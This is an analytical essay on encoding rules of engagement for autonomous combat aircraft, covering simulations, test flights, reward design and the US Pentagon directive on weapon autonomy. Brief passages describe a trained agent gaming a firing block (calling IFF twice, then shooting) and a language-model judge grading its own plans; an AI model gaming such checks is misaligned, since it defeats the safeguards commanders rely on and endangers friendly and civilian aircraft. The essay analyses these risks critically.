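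Before a mission, the commander would work through scenarios in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other specialists. They would slow down fast events and speed up slow ones so that people could follow each decision. The resulting directive would describe the machine and its operating conditions, and specify the missions it may carry out. It would record the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and divide responsibility between the manufacturer and the commander. Once out of contact, the machine would compare the situation with the scenarios in the directive and take the actions authorised there. It would send back a record when communications returned.

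Devitt admits that the medical precedent is discouraging. Plenty of evidence shows that care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because patients' conditions change in ways that are hard to plan for. She replies that designers can limit what a machine does and that a machine will not change its mind about the agreement. Limiting the machine to a few well-understood tasks would help, but the second point doesn't address the main problem, which is that a machine that follows its directive exactly can still meet a situation nobody simulated.

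### Language models checked against rules

Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration*, left the rules in plain English and had a language model apply them. They simulated a military checkpoint with four gates, guarded by drones and ground robots. The simulation's thirty rules included ten numbered rules of engagement. ROE-01 forbids lethal force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent. ROE-05 forbids an operator's instructions from overriding the rules, which excludes the kind of override that Arkin's design allows. ROE-10 is a form of default refusal that limits the machines to defensive monitoring when intent is ambiguous.

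When a command arrives, a program selects the three rules whose wording is closest to the command's. The language model receives these rules, the command and the current state of the machines, and writes a plan listing the actions to take. A "JudgeLLM", which is the same model with different instructions, checks the plan against the rules before the machines act, then checks afterwards whether they followed the plan.

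Selecting rules by their wording can leave out the ones that matter. One part of the similarity score is the number of words the command and the rule share, divided by the number of different words in the two combined. The test command "Send all assets to the east gate immediately" shares three of sixteen different words with the rule that every gate must have at least one machine, so this part of the score is 3/16, or about 0.19. It is zero for ROE-05, the rule against operators overriding the others, which shares no words with the command.

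The team gave ten commands to each of four small open models running on a desktop computer without a graphics processor. By the judge's verdicts, Gemma-2B succeeded on all ten. The percentages for each type of command imply nine successes for Mistral-7B, eight for LLaMA-3.1-8B and two for Qwen-2.5-7B. On a stricter measure, which required models to follow every action and rule exactly, Gemma still had ten successes and LLaMA had seven.

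This is weak evidence that the framework enforces rules of engagement. The percentages imply that the "policy" category contained only one command, and none of the ten commands was a request to use a weapon. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true failure rate of about one in four. Gemma's accuracy score of 0.95, where 1 means no errors, would fit one misjudged mission in ten, which is hard to reconcile with its perfect record. The main measure of success was the judge's verdict, so each model largely graded its own output.

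The models' slowness would be another problem in air combat. Gemma took an average of 4.17 seconds from command to completion, and Qwen took 6.79. That may be fast enough at a checkpoint, but two fighters approaching each other at a combined 500 metres per second would come about 2 km closer in 4.17 seconds.

### Executable legal clauses

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes turning orders into legal documents that software can execute. Each relevant paragraph of a mission plan would have a matching clause in code that states a condition, the act permitted or forbidden, and any notice required. An officer's approval would bring the text and the code into force together. Before each act, a checker called a "legal interlock" would allow it, deny it or refer it to a named person. If that person approved, the system could carry out only the exact act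 described. For some kinds of attack, the clauses could require approval from several officers.

Before launch, the aircraft would receive the clauses it needs to work without a link. These would set the mission's area, duration and target types, and the aircraft's authority would end at those limits. In the paper's fictional example, a search-and-rescue drone flies in mountains where the link is likely to drop. An onboard chip checks every manoeuvre against four clauses and stores the results. When the link returns, ground software checks the results against two more clauses.

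The drone would also learn only then that a commander had cancelled the mission. Suppose the link drops at 10:00, the commander cancels the mission at 10:10 and the drone's authority lapses at 10:40. For up to thirty minutes, the drone could correctly apply a permission that no longer exists. A shorter time limit would reduce this risk but also end more missions the commander still wanted.

People who receive too many approval requests start to approve them by reflex. To address this, the proposal's clauses would limit the number of requests and, if too many arrived, would narrow what the system may do or bring in a second approver. Blycha and colleagues accept that their design cannot ensure that a person considers each request carefully.

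Blycha and colleagues also want any machine-learning component that oversees another to be able to restrict the other's authority but never extend it. The clauses could require the two components to use different models, partly because research has found that language models score their own outputs more favourably. Solanki's team used the same model for both roles. Blycha and colleagues have not tested their design, and they leave applying it to lethal autonomous weapons for a later paper.

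### Terms that resist definition

Critics of encoded rules can point to terms such as "hostile intent", which lawyers call open-textured because their meaning is clear in typical cases but uncertain in borderline ones. ROE-01 has this problem because no sensor can detect intent directly.

One reply is to replace the term with conditions sensors can measure, as Aegis doctrine statements do. This works when commanders know the enemy and the setting well. But it means people make the judgement in advance, and the conditions may fit aircraft they did not have in mind, as when the Patriot criteria for anti-radiation missiles fitted a returning Tornado.

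Blycha and colleagues propose another way to handle terms that depend on context. A language-based evaluator would judge the act against the rule's original wording, and a fixed clause would test measurable conditions. If the act passed the fixed clause but seemed to conflict with the wording, a human would decide. This is safer than relying on either check alone, but it leaves the hardest cases to a person whom the aircraft may be unable to contact.

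Husain and Porter (2017) raise a related objection in *Artificial Intelligence Approaches To UCAV Autonomy*. They argue that hand-written rules cannot cover every situation a combat drone may meet, because the combinations multiply and designers cannot imagine them all. Twenty yes-or-no conditions give more than a million combinations. They propose letting a neural network learn how to fly the mission and placing a hard limit on its actions. This approach suits rules of engagement fairly well, since a prohibition can apply in a million situations without anyone listing them. It works less well for deciding when force is necessary.

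### Conflicting rules

Rules can also contradict each other. Arkin's governor never fires when a prohibition conflicts with an obligation, which is predictable but may leave troops undefended. Solanki's team gave each rule a priority, which allows finer choices.

Ranking rules by priority can still produce poor results. Suppose each of the checkpoint's four gates has one machine, there are no spares, and one machine's battery is running low. A high-priority rule requires a machine at every gate, and a medium-priority rule requires a machine with a low battery to return to base or be replaced. The software would keep the machine at its gate until the battery died, leaving the gate unguarded anyway.

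The best reply is that designers can look for such conflicts before a mission. A computer can quickly test a million combinations of twenty conditions, which no human staff could do with a written order. But the search covers only the conditions in the program, so it would have missed the conflict at the gate if nobody had included battery level.

### Correct logic and wrong inputs

A program can apply every rule correctly and still attack a friendly aircraft. If the governor had received the Patriot computer's label for the Tornado in 2003, it would have classed the aircraft as an enemy missile and found no prohibition that applied. If it also had an obligation to defend the battery, it would probably have approved the shot.

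Turning probabilities into true-or-false statements can hide the risk of error. If a rule needs five independent conditions and the software accepts each as true at 95 per cent certainty, the chance that all five are true is only about 77 per cent (0.95⁵), but the logical test would treat them as certain. An enemy can also deceive the sensors. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that reports a truck with 95 per cent confidence when it is pointed at cardboard cut-outs of wheels.

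Arkin's team replied that accurate identification should eventually be possible and that outside intelligence could improve it. Blycha and colleagues propose that the software reject data whose source or integrity it cannot verify. This would stop forged or altered data, but not errors in data from a genuine source. The false track in the F/A-18 shootdown came from genuine American equipment and could have passed such a check.

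The objection refutes any claim that encoded rules make a weapon safe by themselves. The rules can still be useful, because some errors, including several in 1994, come from ignoring a rule or failing to check a fact.

### Who is responsible

Devitt quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro's argument that a person who approves lethal force must have time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and must be accountable for the decision. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which Devitt also cites, wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It also wants effective human supervision of autonomous weapons, with the ability to intervene and deactivate them in time. Writing rules in advance does not give anyone that ability.

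Devitt replies that commanders can be responsible for actions they authorised earlier, and that planning may give them more time to think than combat would. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that "meaningful human control" assumes close management of machines with little autonomy, whereas military commanders already give subordinates an aim and limits and leave the details to them. The comparison is imperfect because a human subordinate can recognise when an order no longer serves its purpose. Hepworth and colleagues themselves conclude that machines meet several of the principles behind this style of command only in some contexts.

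Devitt's own conditions for responsibility also limit her reply. A person must be able to foresee the consequences of a decision reasonably well, and a commander who received only part of the relevant information cannot be fully responsible for the result. Advance approval is therefore most convincing for a narrow task in a well-understood setting, such as a torpedo sent to disable a particular ship, and much less convincing for a fighter looking for targets among friendly aircraft and airliners. The records that Blycha and colleagues propose would show who approved a rule and which version was in force, but not whether the officer understood what the software would do.

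## Simulated and test-flown air combat under rules

Software can also learn to fight by trial and error in a simulator. It keeps whatever tactics score well, including some that air forces forbid their human pilots to use. A public example was the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held in 2019 and 2020.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA wanted to know whether software could learn to dogfight, or fight another aircraft at close range. It chose eight teams, from a four-person firm to Lockheed Martin. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the arena that the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built for them. Two simulated F-16s fought each other in a program that ran much faster than real time.

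APL also supplied practice opponents. The simplest, called Zombie, flew straight and level like a cruise missile. A scripted opponent chose responses to suit the state of the fight, such as slowing sharply to make a pursuer overshoot. The most advanced, AlphaMav0, learned by self-play, in which the newest version of an agent fights stored copies of earlier versions and meets the stronger ones more often. When the newest version wins often enough, the system stores a copy and starts training the next. The agent learns from the result of each fight, so nobody has to show it a manoeuvre.

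In the final in August 2020, an agent from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat the other teams' agents and then an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger. It beat Banger 5–0, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). Banger never fired a shot, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* (2020). Five fights against one pilot are a small sample, since a pilot with a 45 per cent chance of winning each fight would lose five in a row about one time in twenty. Heron's record against other agents, 213 kills and 16 losses, comes from many more fights.

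Heron's agent turned straight towards its opponent, fired its gun head-on and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. American pilots in training normally may not come within 500 feet of each other or attack head-on. These limits prevent accidents and also make sense in combat, where a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the debris. GTRI, the Georgia Tech research institute that entered a rival team, describes the head-on shot as difficult and not typical of fighter pilots.

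The contest did not impose these limits, so the agent broke no rules. Human pilots learn such limits in training, but a learning agent has only those its designers put into the simulator. The 5–0 score therefore reflects both the agent's precise flying and its freedom to take shots that human pilots train to avoid. A rematch with a 500-foot limit and no head-on attacks could show how much each contributed.

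Both sides also knew far more than a crew would in combat. APL designed Banger's headset display to match the information the agent received, including the opponent's distance, relative altitude and closing speed. The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020) notes that such perfect information does not exist in real combat. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the contest for DARPA, told the site that the agent might have exploited "some weird digital artifact" in the simulation. DARPA quoted him as saying the agent had beaten the pilot "in this limited environment".

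For rules of engagement, the most important simplification was that the other aircraft was always the enemy. An agent trained this way can learn to attack any aircraft it meets, and none of its training fights would correct this mistake.

### The X-62A and the Gripen

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme then put AI agents trained by machine learning into a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 whose control software engineers can change between flights. The agents first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 they flew it in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could take control. Because both aircraft carried people, these flights were subject to the training limits that AlphaDogfight had left out.

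The US Air Force said in April 2024 that the two aircraft flew nose-to-nose within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their combined speed, they would have covered 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot who waited until then to see whether the agent would turn away would have had almost no time to react. The agent therefore had to respect the limit itself, or another program had to step in early. The Air Force did not announce who won, so the flights do not show how much the limits reduced combat performance.

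The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) helped pay for the work. In AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, an AFRL official describes testing that moves from a digital environment to the X-62A, then to uncrewed flights for final validation. On 2 May 2024, the Secretary of the Air Force flew in an F-16 under AI control, according to Johns Hopkins APL. His flight showed confidence in the software's flying but did not test whether the software could choose targets.

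Bill Gray, chief test pilot of the Air Force Test Pilot School, said in a statement from Edwards Air Force Base that every lesson from the flights applies to "every task you could give to an autonomous system". That is plausible for the testing methods, but engineers can check a distance limit far more easily than a rule about identification.

The Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German software company Helsing tested an AI pilot for combat beyond visual range in 2025. In three flights between 28 May and 3 June, Helsing's agent, Centaur, manoeuvred a Gripen E fighter with a human pilot aboard. On the third flight the opponent was a real Gripen D. Centaur advised the pilot when to fire, and the pilot decided whether to do so. This division of work is a rule of engagement. It is simple to encode because the software does not control the weapon, but it requires a human in the cockpit or a working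 link to one. The flights did not test identification, because everyone knew which aircraft was the opponent.

### A penalty in training

Designers can try to teach a learned pilot a rule by subtracting points when it breaks the rule in training. Suppose a kill earns 1 point, shooting a friend costs 5, and an unidentified aircraft has a 0.1 chance of being a friend. The expected value of firing is

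0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4

Holding fire scores 0 and firing at unidentified aircraft scores more on average, so the agent learns to fire. This is the correct behavior under the scores it received, but one shot in ten will still hit a friendly aircraft. Because the rule is encoded as a penalty, the agent breaks it whenever the expected gain from firing outweighs the expected penalty.

The penalty works like the cost ratio in the firing threshold. With a penalty of 5, the agent fires whenever the odds that the target is an enemy are better than 5 to 1. Here the odds are 9 to 1, so the designers would have to raise the penalty above 9 to stop the agent from firing. A penalty of 20 would do that, but the agent would then also hold fire when 95 per cent of its targets were enemies, because the expected reward for firing, 0.95 − (0.05 × 20), is slightly negative.

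The agent may also be able to fly closer and identify the target first. Suppose it identifies targets reliably this way but loses some chances to shoot, so that it makes only a share *k* of the enemy kills it would otherwise make. Identifying first is then worth 0.9*k*, which is better than 0.4 if *k* is above about 0.44. A penalised agent would therefore learn to identify its targets when this was fairly safe, and to stop when the enemy's missiles made it too dangerous. Commanders may want that flexibility, but if they meant the rule to hold in every case, the agent would break it when identifying first was most dangerous.

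What the agent learns also depends on the mix of aircraft in its simulator. If half of the unidentified aircraft in a real war were friends, the expected value of firing would be 0.5 − 2.5 = −2, but the agent would keep firing unless it could detect that the mix had changed. If the simulator contained no friends, as in AlphaDogfight, the agent would never incur the penalty, so the penalty would have no effect on its training.

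Penalties can have side effects too. DeMay and colleagues describe "reward shaping", in which designers use expert knowledge to reward an agent more often than the result of the fight alone would. They warn that it often encourages unintended behaviour and limits the agent's ability to find the best tactics. For example, an agent penalised for passing within 500 feet might learn to avoid close combat altogether. APL preferred to start its agents on easier tasks and gradually increase the difficulty.

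*A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) describes another approach, multi-objective learning, in which the agent receives a separate score for each goal, such as saving fuel, avoiding detection or staying safe. A score for friendly fire would at least show designers how many friendly aircraft an agent shot to get its kills. Someone would still have to set the cost ratio by deciding how to weigh the scores against each other.

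### A hard block

Alternatively, a program placed between the agent and the weapon can block any forbidden shot, as Arkin's ethical governor was meant to do. If the rules require the target to be identified, the program blocks the shot in the example even though firing is worth 0.4 to the agent, and it would still do so if the value of a kill were raised to 100.

| Situation | Value of firing | Agent trained with a penalty of 5 | Agent with a hard block |
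|---|---|---|---|
| Unidentified, one in ten is a friend | 0.4 | Fires | Holds |
| Unidentified, half are friends, but the agent cannot tell | −2 | Fires | Holds |
| Correctly identified as an enemy | 1 | Fires | Fires |
| A friend wrongly identified as an enemy | −5 | Fires | Fires |

A hard block enforces a rule much more reliably than a penalty, but, like the governor, it fails when the identification is wrong, as in the last row.

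A block added after training can also leave the aircraft in danger. An agent that has learned to fly straight at its opponent and shoot first will still make that approach. If the block then prevents the shot, the agent is in front of the enemy's gun with no practised way out. Training the agent with the block should help, because manoeuvres that lead to forbidden shots would earn no reward. But the agent might learn to satisfy the test without meeting its purpose. If a second unanswered IFF call counted as identification, for example, it could learn to call twice and fire.

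Limits on movement are harder to enforce than limits on weapons, because a program can refuse to launch a missile at the last moment but can't stop an aircraft in the air. If two fighters are closing on a collision course at 1,760 feet per second and one turns away at 5 g, or about 161 feet per second squared, it needs about 2.5 seconds to move 500 feet to the side (√(2 × 500 ÷ 161)). In that time the aircraft close by about 4,400 feet. Software enforcing the limit would have to take over while they were still farther apart than that, often when the agent would have turned away by itself. Designers must accept either some needless interruptions or some risk of breaking the limit.

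The two methods work best together. The block can enforce rules that commanders never want broken, such as a ban on firing without a release, while penalties teach the agent to avoid situations where the block would have to act. Penalties alone suit preferences, such as saving missiles.

### Firing rules in simulated long-range combat

Most of the AI pilots described so far fought at close range. Gorton and colleagues, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, recommend more research on combat beyond visual range. Brazilian researchers have run large simulations of it, varying when fighters fire.

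Dantas, Costa and colleagues (2021), in *Engagement Decision Support for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat*, simulated 3,729 two-against-two fights. Each aircraft carried four missiles with a range of up to 40 nautical miles, and both sides wanted to patrol the same point. The team varied the distance at which a pilot committed to an attack, the point at which he fired, the risk he would accept, and whether he had a receiver that warned of enemy radar. Removing the receiver deprives the pilot of a source of information, which is a simple form of the fog of war.

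They scored each engagement with an index that experts had helped to define:

index = 0.2 × (share of missiles left) + 0.4 × (closeness to the patrol point) + 0.4 × (distance of the enemies from it)

Each part runs from 0 to 1. The closeness score, for example, falls from 0.99 when the aircraft is 8 km from the point to 0.01 at 12 km. A model trained on the simulations predicted the index with a typical error of 0.05 and explained almost 80 per cent of the variation.

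The index measures how well a pilot holds a patrol point and has no term for friendly fire. Firing one of four missiles lowers it by 0.05 (0.2 × 1/4), whichever aircraft the missile hits. An agent trained to maximise the index would treat a missile that shot down a friendly aircraft as no worse than one that missed. This omission is acceptable in a study of when to engage, but it makes the index unsuitable for judging an identification rule.

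*Supervised Machine Learning for Effective Missile Launch Based on Beyond Visual Range* (Dantas, Costa and colleagues, 2022) describes a later, larger experiment of 7,200 fights, with 240 combinations of settings run 30 times each. Four red fighters attacked four or six blue ones. The team varied fifteen settings, including the blue radar's tracking range, from 150 to 300 km, and the blue side's firing rule.

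That rule set the firing distance as a percentage of the missile's estimated range in the given conditions. Red always fired at 60 per cent, while blue's setting ranged from 50 to 70 per cent. If the missile can reach 60 km, red fires at 36 km and blue somewhere between 30 and 42 km. If the aircraft are closing at 600 metres per second, blue fires up to ten seconds before or after red.

An identification rule has the same effect as lowering the percentage of range at which a pilot fires. With a 60 km range, a pilot who can't identify the target until it is 20 km away fires at 33 per cent, and one who must see it by eye at 3 km fires at 5 per cent. Both percentages are far below those the team tested, so the results don't show how a force would fare under a strict identification rule.

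In most of these simulations the missiles missed, even though a missile that came within 10 metres of its target had a 90 per cent chance of destroying it. The team trained several models to predict which shots would succeed. The best reached an F1 score of 0.465 out of a possible 1. This score combines the share of predicted hits that were real with the share of real hits that the model predicted. If the two shares were equal, the model would have failed to identify more than half of the successful shots, and more than half of the hits it predicted would have been misses. A human or a program that relied on its predictions to decide when to fire would still waste many missiles. As in Vietnam, the value of permission to fire from far away would depend on how often the missiles hit.

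### Adding fog to a combat simulator

Many games include a simple fog of war. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) defines it as a player's inability to see enemy units that are out of range or out of the line of sight. This leaves out mistaken identity, because in a typical game the player knows which side a unit is on once it comes into view.

In AFSIM, a military simulator owned by the US government, each simulated commander acts on what the sensors report instead of the true positions. AFRL's *Advanced Framework for Simulation Integration & Modeling* (2022) describes AFSIM's models of how sensors follow targets and combine their reports, and says these models let users represent the fog of war.

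Tryhorn (2021), in *Exploring Fog of War Concepts in Wargame Scenarios*, a thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, gives a method for adding fog to AFSIM:

1. List the sensors that inform the commander and the links that carry reports and orders.
2. Choose a fault. A sensor's measurements can become less accurate, it can need more detections before it reports a track, or it can cut out. A link can become slow, drop messages or fail.
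3. Run the scenario many times at one level of the fault, and measure how well the mission goes.
4. Change the level and repeat, to find where the mission starts to fail.

Tryhorn built this into a tool that finds every sensor and link in a scenario and lists their settings in one window. In his test scenario, a ground-based air-defence group with radars, a commander and three missile launchers had to protect ten tanks from five bombers. The group failed if it lost more than half of the tanks. He ran the scenario 100 times at each level of fog of war.

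| Fault | Average tanks lost, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| No failed links | 0.25 |
| One of three launchers cut off | 0.75 |
| Two of three launchers cut off | More than 5 |
| Commander or a sensor platform cut off | 10 |
| Message queue limited to 5 | 0.22 |
| Message queue limited to 3 | 1.22 |
| Message queue limited to 2 | 4.03 |
| Message queue limited to 1 | 8.04 |

The queue size is the number of messages that can wait for a radio to send them. When the queue is full, the radio drops new messages and the sender has to try again. Reducing the queue size from 5 to 3 increased the defenders' average losses by about one tank, while reducing it from 3 to 1 increased them by almost seven. A force could therefore lose some of its communications with little effect and then fail quickly after a slightly larger loss. Launcher failures show a similar pattern, because the remaining launchers could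 cover for the first failure but not the second.

Some of the other results are doubtful. The defenders failed when the radar's angle errors reached 2.5 to 3 per cent, but they tolerated range errors of up to about 125 km, which should have made missiles with a 100-metre blast radius useless. Tryhorn suggests that the simulator may have been faulty or that the defenders' spare missiles may have compensated for the errors. A simulator fault seems more likely, since the spare missiles would have missed by the same distance.

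Tryhorn, Dill and colleagues later published the method in a journal article, *Modeling fog of war effects in AFSIM* (2023). *Applying Fog Analysis Tool to AFSIM Multi-Domain CLASS Scenarios* extends the method to cyber, land, air, sea and space scenarios and reports that more fog disrupted decisions in all of them.

The air-defence scenario contained no friendly or civilian aircraft, so holding fire could only hurt the defenders. If Tryhorn had added a strict identification rule, it would have led to more tank losses without sparing any friendly or civilian aircraft. The same would be true of the Brazilian simulations and of AlphaDogfight. The loosest firing rule is likely to look best in a simulation that contains only enemies.

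### How to measure a strict rule

A fair test has to count friends shot as well as enemies, as the figures from the earlier illustration show. Suppose a force meets 100 unknown aircraft, 70 enemies and 30 friends. Fog raises the share of friends that are silent on IFF from one in twenty to one in three. It also raises false NCTR matches from 7 to 20 per cent of friends and lowers correct matches from 70 to 60 per cent of enemies.

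| Conditions | Rule for firing | Enemies fired on | Friends fired on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | IFF silence alone | 70 | 1.5 |
| Clear | IFF silence and an NCTR match | 49 | 0.1 |
| Fog | IFF silence alone | 70 | 10 |
| Fog | IFF silence and an NCTR match | 42 | 2 |

Under the loose rule, fog increases the number of friends fired on from 1.5 to 10. Counting only attacks on enemies would miss this increase and make the loose rule seem better and unharmed by fog.

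The strict rule also gives up fewer shots at enemies for each friend it spares in fog than in clear conditions. In clear conditions it gives up 21 shots to spare 1.4 friends, or 15 for each friend. In fog it gives up 28 to spare 8, or 3.5 for each friend. Commanders who relax identification because poor information keeps them from meeting the strict standard would be doing so when that standard protects the most friends. However, the table does not count the harm that the spared enemies would do, which might also be greater in fog.

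Neither the two Brazilian studies nor Tryhorn's air-defence test varied an identification rule. The X-62A and Gripen flights tested whether software could fly in combat against a known opponent. None of this work measures how many shootdowns of enemy aircraft a strict rule prevents or how many friendly aircraft it saves. The best public figures on that trade-off are still the combat records from Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War, but missiles, training and opponents changed along with the rules. Air forces may have measured the trade-off in classified simulations.

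In a simulator, researchers could run the same fights under several identification rules, keep everything else the same, and report enemy kills, own losses and friendly-fire losses separately. The experiment would need friendly and civilian aircraft, transponders that sometimes fail, false radar matches and links that drop out. AFSIM's sensor and communication faults would cover some of these conditions, but the identification errors would need separate modelling. Researchers could also compare agents trained with penalties to agents with a hard block, and test both with a mix of aircraft not used in training.

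### DARPA's next step

American researchers are now moving to combat beyond visual range, where these questions matter most. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* (2026) describes this as the next step and mock dogfights between AI-flown fighters within visual range as routine. (CCA stands for collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly with crewed fighters.) DARPA had already started its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme to develop software for several aircraft fighting together at long range, with simulation models that account for uncertainty.

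Long-range combat gives a learning agent less reliable feedback than a dogfight. The agent sees radar tracks instead of an opponent's exact position, and the result of a shot may be unclear. It also shares the airspace with friendly aircraft. The simulator's designers will have to decide how often friendly transponders fail and how many airliners are nearby, and those choices will shape when the agent learns to fire.

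## The Pentagon's autonomy directive and the loss of communications

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets US policy on what armed machines may do without a human. It binds the department's staff, the armed services and their commanders. The first version dates from 2012. The January 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers crewed and uncrewed weapon systems, but not cyber weapons, mines or unarmed drones. It governs how the services design, test and approve weapons. It also requires the people who use them to follow the applicable rules of engagement, but does not set those rules.

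### Who selects the target

The directive classifies a weapon by who selects its targets. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may still find, track and identify possible targets, rank the selected ones, choose the moment to fire and guide the missile to its target. An autonomous weapon can also select targets by itself. The directive calls an autonomous weapon "operator-supervised" if a person can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

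By these definitions, a Patriot battery is a semi-autonomous weapon in its semi-automatic mode and an operator-supervised autonomous weapon in its automatic mode. The definitions do not mention artificial intelligence, so a weapon run by a 1980s computer can meet them.

A specific target group is a discrete group, such as a particular flight of four enemy aircraft that an operator picks out on a screen. An operator who permits attacks on any aircraft of a certain model has not selected such a group, because a model is a type of target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) used the same phrase without defining it, which left room to argue that choosing a model was enough.

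### Human judgement, testing and approval

The directive is best known for requiring that a weapon's design leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a human to approve each shot. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 text, told Breaking Defense that it does not prohibit developing any particular weapon.

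Each weapon must also complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing.

The directive requires the services to test weapons under realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures, and to test them again after software changes. Testing is meant to help reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives. The directive adds that this does not mean minimizing risk by never firing. The firing threshold involves the same trade-off, but the directive gives no number for it.

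Most autonomous weapons need senior approval twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon both times. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the first approval, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for the second. The reviewers check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that lawyers have examined the weapon, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. A large change to its algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment requires a new review.

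Some weapons do not need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to act as autonomous ones
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other materiel
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against materiel targets
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some kinds of jamming

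The exemption for defending bases would cover Patriot's automatic mode, despite the shootdowns of 2003. The speed of ballistic missiles is a good reason for the exemption. Exempt weapons must still pass the ordinary tests and legal checks, but the three senior officials do not have to ask whether an automatic mode is suitable when many friendly aircraft are flying nearby.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. Legislative text catalogued by the Emerging Technology Observatory would require the Secretary of Defense to notify Congress within 30 days of any waiver. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon, so outsiders cannot easily tell how strict the reviews are.

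A survey by GAO, the congressional audit agency, gives some reason to doubt that programmes always follow such policies closely. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the survey of officials from ten of more than 300 military AI projects. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The directive requires a monitoring regime before the services field an autonomous weapon that needs senior review. But GAO asked about a separate set of AI guidelines, and some of the ten projects were tools or at an early stage, so the survey does not show that anyone broke the directive.

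### The lost-communications sentence

The 2012 directive required a weapon to be designed so that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", it would not select and engage targets by itself unless an authorised human operator had already selected them. A later Department of Defense copy updated a reference elsewhere but kept this wording unchanged.

The rule on lost communications applied only to semi-autonomous weapons aboard uncrewed platforms or integrated with them, so it did not cover a missile on a crewed fighter or a weapon the department had classed as autonomous. Meeting the rule was also a condition for skipping the senior review, and the directive let senior officials approve weapons that fell outside such conditions. A service could therefore still seek approval for a drone that would choose new targets after losing its link.

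The 2023 text does not contain the sentence. "Communications degradation" now appears only in a list of things that can cause a weapon to fail.

| Provision | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost link on an uncrewed platform | A semi-autonomous weapon must not engage targets that nobody selected | No separate rule |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other constraints |
| If the weapon cannot keep to them | End the engagement or "seek" operator input | End the engagement or "obtain" operator input |
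| Autonomous defence of uncrewed vehicles | Needs senior review | Exempt if an operator supervises and the target is materiel |

The definitions preserve much of the old prohibition. If a drone's software is meant to start choosing its own targets when the link drops, the drone has an autonomous mode, so it needs senior review unless another exemption applies. The change from "seek" to "obtain" may make the rule slightly stricter, because a weapon that sends a request over a dead link has sought input without obtaining it.

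The directive dropped a requirement that engineers could test directly by cutting the link, showing the weapon a new target and checking that it did not fire. Testers can still do this under the general rules on failures, but those rules require only that failures be acceptably rare, and the directive no longer specifically mentions firing on a new target after the link is lost.

Other changes mattered less than they might seem to. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new definition of an autonomous weapon drops "human" before "operator", but the directive defines an operator as a person. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023) called the revision the first major update since 2012, when he led the group that drafted the original, but Horowitz called it "not a major policy change". Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) also thought it had clarified the review process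 without adding major limits.

### Three cases after a lost link

Suppose an uncrewed jet armed with air-to-air missiles operates as a semi-autonomous weapon. Its operator selects one enemy fighter and gives the jet five minutes to attack it within an area marked on the map. The communications link fails one minute later.

| Event after the link fails | Semi-autonomous weapon | Autonomous weapon with senior approval |
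|---|---|---|
| The jet comes within range of the selected fighter | May fire within the operator's limits | May fire within its approved limits |
| Another fighter of the same model appears | Must hold fire | May fire if the approval and the ROE allow it |
| An enemy missile approaches the jet | May jam it or turn away | May also shoot it down if the approval and the ROE allow it |

Both versions of the directive let the jet finish its attack on the selected target, because a human made the selection before the link failed. The jet may fire if it reaches a firing position in the fourth minute, but in the sixth it must break off, because the time has run out and it can't obtain more input. The software must also verify that it is still tracking the same aircraft. If the radar loses the fighter behind a mountain and finds a similar one ten seconds later, the second aircraft may not be the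 one the operator selected. The rules of engagement may be stricter than the directive, for example by requiring a fresh report that no friendly aircraft are nearby.

If a second fighter of the same model appears after the link fails, the jet must not attack it, even if its software is certain of the model. The operator selected one aircraft, and under the 2023 definition a model is not a target group. This prohibition does not apply if the operator selected a flight of four that includes the second fighter, but that can be hard to establish. If the radar showed only two aircraft at the time of selection and two more appear nearby after the link fails, the software has to decide whether they belong to the flight, and the directive gives no test for this.

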